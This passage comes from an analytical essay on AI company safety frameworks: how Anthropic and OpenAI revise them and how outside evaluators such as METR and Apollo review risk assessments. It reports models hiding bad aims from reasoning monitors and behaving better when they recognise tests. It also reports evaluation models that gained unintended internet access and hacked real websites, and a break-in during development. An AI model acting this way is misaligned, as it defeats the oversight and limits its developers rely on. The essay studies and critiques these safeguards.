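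| Unknown risks | Regular open-ended testing by a named team | Knowing how much the testing has missed |
| Misuse safeguards | A maximum success rate for jailbreaks in a described test | Working out how many real attacks would follow from that rate |
| Loss of control | Tests of isolation and monitoring, with automatic pauses | Showing what a capable model would do if it thought nobody was watching |
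| Discretionary wording | "Will" instead of "may", with a deadline | Nothing |
| Authority to stop | A named person with a veto and no responsibility for sales | Nothing |

Acceptable risk is the least obvious entry in the table. A company can decide how much of a risk to accept before it can measure that risk. But once it publishes a limit, people will ask whether its models are within it, and at present the company would often have to say it doesn't know. This is probably one reason no company has published a limit.

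The science also has to catch up with risks that now appear during development. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially because of this shift. The institute isn't trying to impose requirements, but it plans to work with companies on better practices that could later become formal standards.

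Loss of control has the weakest provisions in these frameworks and is the area that most needs new science. A company can't yet specify a test that would prove a very capable model safe, but it can specify what it will do until one exists, as OpenAI did when it promised to halt work on Critical models. That commitment is much more useful if someone other than the people who want to resume work decides what is adequate to end the halt.

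## How changes to a framework should be made

A framework that nobody could change would soon be out of date. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, had no threshold for automated AI research. The company added one in October 2024, and in November 2026 it declared that a later version of the threshold had been met. But if a company can change its framework whenever it likes, it can remove any promise it no longer wants to keep, even a precise, measurable one.

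### Who can change the text

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide on changes to their frameworks internally. OpenAI has one procedure for changing its Preparedness Framework and another for its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law.

| | Anthropic's RSP | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's compliance document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares a change | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it | The Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation | Senior staff or the Safety Advisory Group propose it; the legal department runs the process |
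| Who has the last word | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | Not specified; a board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee material changes |
| When the public finds out | By the day the change takes effect | No deadline | Up to 30 days after the change, with reasons if it is material |

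The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most independent body in the table. Its trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board, and Fortune reported in October 2026 that they are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly. So they have less to gain from a weaker policy than the founders do. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the board only to consult the trustees about changes, not to get their approval. For example, the trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers, but the board could remove that power over the trustees' objections. The trustees could respond by electing different directors, but that would be a slow and drastic way to fix a bad clause.

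OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is much less independent. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster".

Google DeepMind has also revised its framework several times. METR found that all three leading developers allowed for updates as they learned more about the risks. But Google DeepMind scored poorly in SaferAI's assessment of governance.

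### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 3.4 was still the newest on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated the policy's web page.

A change loosens a framework if the company may now do something that the old text would have stopped. It tightens the framework if the company may no longer do something that the old text allowed. Leaving aside the rewrite of February 2026 and the repeated redefinitions of the research threshold, these are some of the main revisions:

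| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements to a finished model, instead of three | The shorter interval made staff put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones | Looser |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities don't come grouped in levels | Looser |
| March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Tighter |
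| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many people would more likely start with a jailbreak | Looser |
| April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Readers had found the wording unclear | Clearer |
| April 2026 | The trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given | Tighter |
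| July 2026 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Some information is too sensitive to share that widely in a growing company | Looser |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in its public Risk Reports | None given, but its previous report already did this | Tighter |

Several of the changes that loosened the framework are easy to defend. Rushed tests can miss a dangerous ability, so a longer interval may make the results more reliable. But Anthropic had just missed the three-month deadline, which gave it a less admirable reason to want a longer one. The same revision ended a commitment to prevent distillation of models under ASL-2 safeguards. Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic reasoned that these models had not reached the thresholds for harmful capabilities.

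The change to who sees unredacted reports means that fewer employees can judge whether the public version leaves out too much and object if it does, a check Anthropic partly relies on. A minimum of 200 readers also covers a smaller share of the staff as the company grows. It would be 10 percent of 2,000 employees but 4 percent of 5,000. However, each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and regular-clearance staff still get a version with minimal redactions.

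Companies don't always make clear whether a change weakens or strengthens their framework. On its website, Anthropic called the exclusion of insiders "a minor revision, amending a footnote", although it meant that the company's security no longer had to stop them from stealing. In the change log for its 2025 framework, OpenAI introduced its escape clause in an item that begins with "Clarify".

OpenAI's 2025 revision is hard to classify as a whole. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version better organised and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But it noted that OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

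The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks, a change that *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in its headline. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI also gave less priority to safety drills, preferring continuous attacks on its own safeguards. One revision can loosen some rules and tighten others, so any revision procedure has to deal with each change separately.

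### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its framework to combine its safeguards for training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI gave no date for the new version and had not published it by early December.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it rated Astra Critical while the old framework still applied. Although OpenAI hadn't promised to update it by then, the delay mattered because the old framework didn't specify the safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had also promised to review the framework at least once a year. A review doesn't have to lead to a new version, so the public can't tell from the unchanged text whether OpenAI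 kept that promise.

OpenAI has changed its practices through separate announcements, including its August monitoring rules and September safety case guidelines. These changes seem to make its safeguards stricter. But the Preparedness Framework's update procedure covers only the framework itself, so OpenAI could drop the new practices without following that procedure.

Anthropic does something similar. In November Amodei described several voluntary steps, which he hoped "to formalize over time". One of them, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, is not in version 3.4 of the RSP. Better rules for revision would protect only the promises a company has put in its framework.

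### Giving reasons

The least demanding rule would require a company to explain every change. Anthropic mostly does this already, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report. California law requires a justification for material changes. Even so, SaferAI found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification.

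Reasons are more useful if people can later check them. For example, when Anthropic lengthened its test interval to get better tests, it could have promised to publish how many basic testing methods each round left out, so that readers would know whether the extra time had helped. But a company can nearly always think of a reason, and Anthropic had one for every loosening change in the table, so a rule requiring reasons would not have stopped any of them.

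### Notice before a change

A notice period would require the company to publish a proposed change some weeks before it takes effect. To be useful, the notice has to include the draft. OpenAI gave partial notice in February 2025 when it announced that it was working on a revised framework, but its description of the changes, "refinements to our risk thresholds, mitigation strategies, and more", was too vague for anybody to object to (OpenAI, 2025).

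After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in 2026, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and the company corrected them 37 days later. With a notice period, it could have corrected them before the policy took effect. Publishing the draft early need not have delayed the rewrite much, because near-final drafts had already circulated among staff for at least three months.

The disadvantage of a delay is that a company may have to defend an unpopular change for weeks while the old rule still applies. But the delay is meant to give people who relied on the old promise time to respond. Changes that tighten the framework need no delay. In an emergency, a framework could allow a temporary exception that expires after 30 days unless the company completes the normal process.

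### Independent approval

Giving notice of a change lets people object, but the company can ignore them. Christiano favoured independent approval in 2023, which would be a stronger check. If someone outside management had to approve every change that loosened the framework, the people under pressure to release a model could not remove a rule that blocked its release.

An approving body will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a company proposes ten loosening changes, six sensible and four harmful, and the body blocks three of the harmful ones and one of the sensible ones. If the harmful changes are all equally bad and the sensible ones equally good, requiring approval is worthwhile as long as a harmful change does more than a third as much harm as a sensible one does good. The company can also improve a sensible proposal that was blocked and resubmit it, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe.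 But a body that approves everything may make harmful changes look more respectable.

Anthropic could easily adopt this rule by requiring the trust to approve any change that loosens the framework. The trust would also have to decide which changes count as loosening, or the company could avoid the rule by calling a change minor. Of the changes in the table, the exclusion of insiders would have been the best test of the rule. The trustees could have asked how many employees were able to steal a model, and whether the company had excluded them because the risk was low or because protecting against them was hard.

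It is uncertain how readily the trust would use a veto. The April 2026 revision gave it the power to request an external review of a Risk Report, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report, and he thought it should at least do so next time. OpenAI would need to give a similar veto to its board's safety committee, because the company's leadership controls the Safety Advisory Group.

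### No loosening near a threshold

A company has the most to gain from loosening a rule just before the rule becomes burdensome. It could therefore promise not to loosen any requirement tied to a capability threshold while one of its models is close to that threshold.

Three of Anthropic's revisions show why this matters. It excluded insiders in the same month that it activated ASL-3. It removed its lower research threshold two weeks after admitting that that threshold was becoming hard to rule out. In July 2026, it made the remaining research threshold harder to reach. METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed that threshold by a date one week later.

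This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rules to escape them. A company learns most about a threshold when its models come close to it, because that is when its staff have to decide what the words mean. Anthropic writes that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the threshold's many redefinitions support this. A complete ban on changes could therefore force a company to follow a rule that everyone knows is wrong.

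The company could instead correct the rule for future models but judge the current one by the old version. If the old rule was too strict, the company would take an unnecessary precaution with one model. That would be reasonable if the precaution were an extra security control, but it might not be if it were a long pause, so the independent body could have the power to grant an exception.

The rule also needs a clear starting point. Zinner reports that Anthropic first told investors it "may imminently meet" its research threshold, then declared on 10 November that it had done so. The day before, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold. A ban that began only when a released model crossed the threshold would not yet apply. The ban should therefore begin when the company expects to reach the threshold soon or can no longer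 rule out having reached it.

The ban would have applied to OpenAI from 7 August, when the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI announced its rewrite 11 days later. Under the ban, it could still have added safeguards for Critical models, but it could not have dropped its promise to halt development of such models until it had specified adequate safeguards. Without such a rule, OpenAI can drop that promise even while it has a model the promise covers.

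### Fixed dates and triggers

A fixed date can make a company review a framework it has neglected. OpenAI's yearly review does this in principle, but the company doesn't have to publish the result. If it had to publish either a new text or its reasons for keeping the old one, people would at least know that it had considered making changes. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets no date for its next revision, though the company has revised the policy often so far.

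Events such as a serious incident or a model reaching a new capability level could also trigger a review. OpenAI lists industry incidents and changes in model capabilities among the factors for the yearly assessments of its compliance document. The Preparedness Framework would benefit from a stricter rule that bars the company from continuing work on a model at a new level until it has finished the review. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to specify its safeguards for Critical models before continuing with Astra.

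A company could also promise to loosen its framework only at a yearly review, so that it could not time the change to suit a product. This would also delay sensible corrections, a serious drawback when the technology changes as fast as it did in 2026.

The next table applies three of these rules to the main changes that loosened Anthropic's framework and to the trust's new powers. It assumes a 90-day notice period starting on the day each change took effect, and a review every October.

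| Revision | 90 days' notice before loosening | No loosening near a threshold | Loosening only at a yearly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer test interval, October 2024 | Takes effect in January 2025 | Probably allowed, seven months before ASL-3 | Allowed at once |
| No promise to define the next level's tests, March 2025 | Takes effect in late June, after ASL-3 | Probably blocked | Waits until October 2025 |
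| Insiders excluded, May 2025 | Takes effect in August, after ASL-3 | Blocked for the first ASL-3 model | Waits until October 2025 |
| Pause commitment dropped, February 2026 | Takes effect in late May | Blocked for the research threshold that was hard to rule out | Waits until October 2026 |
| New powers for the trust, April 2026 | No delay | Allowed | Allowed at once |
| Fewer readers of unredacted reports, July 2026 | Takes effect in October, after the August Risk Report | Blocked for the section on automated research | Waits until October 2026 |

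The pause commitment shows how much the choice of rule matters. Under a rule requiring 90 days' notice, the commitment would have ended before the summer's security incidents. Under a yearly review, it would still have applied in August, when Anthropic said it did not need to pause. Anthropic might still have decided not to pause, but it would have had to argue that its safeguards met the old standard.

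### How much friction is enough

Karnofsky wants revising a framework to be somewhat difficult, but less difficult than it was in February 2026. His case is strongest for rules that have turned out to be mistaken, since safety staff may waste months on a requirement that protects nobody. Companies that expect outrage whenever they correct an early guess will also make fewer and vaguer promises.

Karnofsky's critics want frameworks to be harder to change because they think companies will otherwise abandon promises that become hard to keep. Anthropic's record supports their concern about timing, since it changed several important rules just as they were about to matter. But some of those rules were badly designed, which supports Karnofsky's case for changing them.

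Both sides could get more of what they want if a formal procedure made frameworks harder to loosen, but not to tighten. Mowshowitz credits public anger with enforcing past commitments, but it is unreliable because people may overlook an important footnote and attack a sensible rewrite. If Anthropic had published its February draft three months early and the trust had approved each loosening change, critics would have had less reason to suspect that the company was simply escaping its promises. Karnofsky would have had a better chance of seeing the revision judged on its merits, though he would have had to accept that the trustees might reject it.

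## How outsiders should check a framework

A company can fail to follow its framework without changing it. Anthropic kept its biological filters off for contractors' chats for 11 months without revising its policy, so stricter rules for revisions would not have caught the lapse. To catch failures like this, someone outside the company has to check what it does.

Outsiders can check whether a company followed its own procedures, whether its risk assessment is sound, and what is happening inside the company between reports.

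| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Late tests, missing reports, approvals that nobody gave | Weak rules, and poor judgement within the rules |
| Review of a risk assessment | Faulty tests, weak arguments, unjustified redactions | Facts the company left out or didn't know, and anything that changes later |
| Continuing access | Dangerous behaviour during training, gaps in monitoring, practices that differ from the company's account | Whatever lies outside the access the company agreed to |

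A compliance review is the easiest outside check to arrange, because an ordinary auditor can compare dates and signatures with what the framework requires. Anthropic promises one about once a year but limits it to procedure, so the reviewer could report that staff finished a round of tests three days late but not whether the tests were any good. A vague framework also makes the review easier to pass, because it sets fewer deadlines that a company could miss.

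Reviewing a risk assessment takes more expertise, and the reviewer still starts from the company's own account, which may be mistaken. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's break-in prompted it to look back through its records. Before then, a reviewer reading the company's risk assessment would have learned nothing about this, but someone inside the company checking how well the tests were isolated might have.

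Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, made a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It added that many dangers depend as much on the model as on the company's controls, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use.

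### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments three times between October 2025 and May 2026. It agreed each time that the risk was low but became more critical of the evidence.

| Review | Subject | METR's view of the risk | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low | The models might pursue bad aims without revealing them in their written reasoning |
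| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | The model might recognise tests of its aims and behave better in them |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this |

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read an unredacted version of the report and an internal critique by an Anthropic team. "Sabotage" here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not penalised the model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to hide its intentions, which makes monitors that read the reasoning less reliable.

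Anthropic first answered that the amount of this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what employees knew. Anthropic let it contact staff privately, but METR managed only one interview before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is a weak test. If one employee in 20 knows about a problem, interviewing one employee at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it, while interviewing 20 at random has about a 64 percent chance.

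An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR thought the redactions in the public report were small and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some of the redacted information.

In March 2026, METR found that several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It had also noticed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests of the model's aims had missed, and it suspected there might be more. Anthropic had prepared a revised report by 3 March, and METR expected the public version to follow it.

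The May review was the most critical. Anthropic had ruled out automated research mainly by asking 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in this survey:

- The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1 percent.
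- The survey's title and wording could have encouraged staff to rule the ability out.
- Anthropic questioned people again only if their answers implied a higher risk.
- One of those people never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no.

METR also doubted that employees could judge AI's effect on their own work, because its earlier trials with software developers had shown how hard this is. Another of its objections to Anthropic's reasoning was that a model that can't replace researchers completely might still run all the experiments while people choose the direction, which could speed up AI progress enormously.

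METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because neither its own tests nor months of public use had given any sign that the model could automate research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report to show that one person had not directly answered. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was also reporting a numerical measure of how well its models could substitute for its researchers. METR had recommended reporting more kinds of evidence, although Anthropic may have had other reasons for adding this one.

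In both March and May, METR was reassured partly by the lack of major incidents since the model's release. A reviewer can't have this evidence before a release, and will never have it for a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered one such model, which was somewhat more capable than any Anthropic had released. Reviewers of the most powerful models may therefore have less evidence than METR had for Opus 4.6.

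### When Anthropic has to accept a review

Anthropic's policy required none of these three reviews. It requires a review only if a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version of the report omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition.

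The next Risk Report is due by February 2027, and it isn't clear whether the review rule will apply to it. Anthropic declared in November that it had met the research threshold, but based this on models it expected to build. If the company concludes that no model in the report has crossed the threshold, it can redact the report heavily without having to accept a review.

The trust could close this gap by requesting a review, though it had not requested one for the August report when that report appeared.

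Once a review is compulsory, or the trust has requested one, these terms apply:

- **Selection:** Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting the board, and the trust must approve the choice.
- **Conflicts of interest:** The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Nor can the individual reviewers or their superiors, who also can't have relatives, partners or housemates at the company. The reviewer's income and reputation can't depend entirely on continued work with AI companies.
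- **Timing:** Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days.
- **Access:** The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic has to withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The company can't withhold information just because it is sensitive.
- **Publication:** The reviewer can't disclose confidential information but is otherwise free to publish, including complaints about how Anthropic treated the review.

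The reviewer must also say whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable, and whether any of them affect its disagreements with Anthropic. These are strong terms for a company to impose on itself, but the timing is a weakness. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before the board receives it, so the review may begin after they have decided to go ahead. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and trust consider a report, but doesn't promise this.

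Thirty days is also short. METR finished its first review 69 days after receiving a draft of Anthropic's report, and took 52 days to complete the two versions of its review on automated research. By then Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review did not cover.

Anthropic may also divide a report among several reviewers. This makes sense because METR, for example, says it lacks expertise in weapons and cybersecurity, and it did not review the weapons sections of the February report. But if each reviewer sees only one part, there may be no outsider who can judge the total risk.

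Karnofsky defended limited requirements because he had doubts about who was qualified to do such reviews. Anthropic gives much the same reason in its policy, saying that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for them. Williams and Freund replied that even if this is true, Anthropic could do more to help create them. A promise to work with such organisations would show that there was demand for their work. Without that promise, they wrote, Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

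Their reply looks stronger now. By October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company was working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several others. A shortage of reviewers is a good reason to review fewer reports or allow more time, but it doesn't explain why only the research threshold makes a review compulsory. Under the current policy, Anthropic could heavily redact a report on a model that helps people make biological weapons and not have to get it reviewed, unless the model also crossed the research threshold.

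### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar pledge. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its new programme fulfils its commitments under the accord.

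Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports.

The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, are narrower. Four organisations each have a specific task:

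- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the company's controls, and check whether its monitoring would notice.
- **METR** will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another test of its monitoring.
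- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks studying whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside the models during training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

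Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Evaluators most need to hear from employees who are worried about a project, but those employees are unlikely to approach them if management will find out first. Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI have already said that former colleagues are afraid to speak. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

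Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily but thought it fell short of Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem fair. Within the training run it is studying, METR can set its own priorities, test intermediate versions of the model and read the monitoring records. This gives it information that tests of a finished model don't reveal. But if the records point to a problem elsewhere in the company, METR will need OpenAI's permission to investigate it.

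### Who can publish, delay or redact

The terms for publication have improved over the past year, though unevenly. Anthropic had a general veto over METR's May review of the company, but did not use it. At about the same time, METR was trying a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI, but none of them had the right to approve the public report.

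| Review | Could the company block the report? | What it could keep out |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic, May 2026 | Yes | Sensitive information, though it removed nothing |
| METR on four developers, early 2026 | No, but each could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information | Any non-public information about itself |
| Compulsory review under Anthropic's policy | No | Confidential information |
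| METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | No | Any non-public information |
| Apollo on OpenAI | No | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce on OpenAI | No | Non-public information, and every result about models used only inside the company |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a security flaw that the company still has to fix, but it can do harm if the company releases the model in the meantime.

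The right to withdraw silently is more troubling. A company that expected a bad report could have left without the public ever knowing it had taken part. METR also admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and objected to redactions only when they mattered a lot, partly to keep good relations with the companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

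Confidentiality is the hardest of these problems, because the evidence that best shows a company's progress may also help its rivals. METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its November assessment of Anthropic, but it had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how heavily the conclusions rely on hidden evidence.

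Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right that Apollo secured at OpenAI, which it calls "meta-transparency". This right matters most for what employees say. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that monitoring was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the company's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and the logs are unclear, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

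Transluce's terms have a larger gap, because it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. The July break-in happened during internal testing, so the public has a strong interest in these results. Transluce will at least give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over the company will see them.

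### Whether the reviewers are independent

METR did much of the outside review described here, at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for financial auditors, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

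The financial ties are weaker. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. AI companies give it free use of their models. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's independence is more open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thought Goodfire's work looked much like a contractor's.

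A reviewer's dependence on developers for access may matter more than its dependence on them for money. In METR's list of assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, the only ones done without the developer's involvement are of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. METR needs permission to examine a closed model properly, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse the next request.

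The value of a favourable review depends on how likely the reviewer was to object to an unsound assessment. Suppose 20 percent of risk assessments are unsound, and reviewers never reject a sound one. If a reviewer catches 60 percent of the unsound ones, an assessment it approves still has about a 9 percent chance of being unsound. If it catches only 10 percent because it lacks expertise or fears losing access, that chance is about 18 percent.

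METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticize the companies it reviews, since it published a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. But in every case it accepted the company's conclusion about the risk, so nobody has seen what would happen if it rejected one. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

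Stricter rules on social ties would shrink an already small pool of reviewers, because many people who understand these models know people who build them. Adding a second reviewer with different ties would help more. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that reviewers need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would also let the second reviewer check the first one's work.

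### What a review needs in order to count

Reviewers need to see the full risk assessment and the data behind it before the company decides whether to proceed. They should be able to choose which employees to interview, and to speak to them without telling management. They also need enough time, which for METR has meant about two months. A company that releases models faster than this could give reviewers ongoing access, so that they already understand its systems when a decision is due.

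To make reviewers more independent, a company could guarantee access for a fixed period, such as two years, and promise not to end it because of an unwelcome finding. Somebody other than the company's managers should choose the reviewer. Anthropic's trust can already reject a candidate, but it would be a stronger check if it also chose the reviewer. Reviewers should disclose their ties to the company, and the company should have no right to end the arrangement without announcing it.

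The most important gap in outside checks is that a bad finding has no consequences. When METR found in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, nothing in the company's policy required it to gather better evidence before releasing another model. Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors act for a regulator with legal powers. Like the nuclear industry's own inspectors, who could not close the Peach Bottom plant themselves, METR can only publish its criticism.

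A company could voluntarily give reviews some force. For example, it could promise not to release a more capable model while a reviewer considered its evidence inadequate, unless the board and the trust overruled the reviewer and published their reasons. The company could still proceed in an emergency, but its managers couldn't ignore the review.

This would also put more pressure on the reviewer. Karnofsky worried that staff would avoid an alarming conclusion if it could force a pause, and an outside evaluator might do the same if it feared losing access. Fixed terms would reduce that fear, but a company that writes its own policy can cancel them. Only a law could give a reviewer access and authority that the company can't take back.
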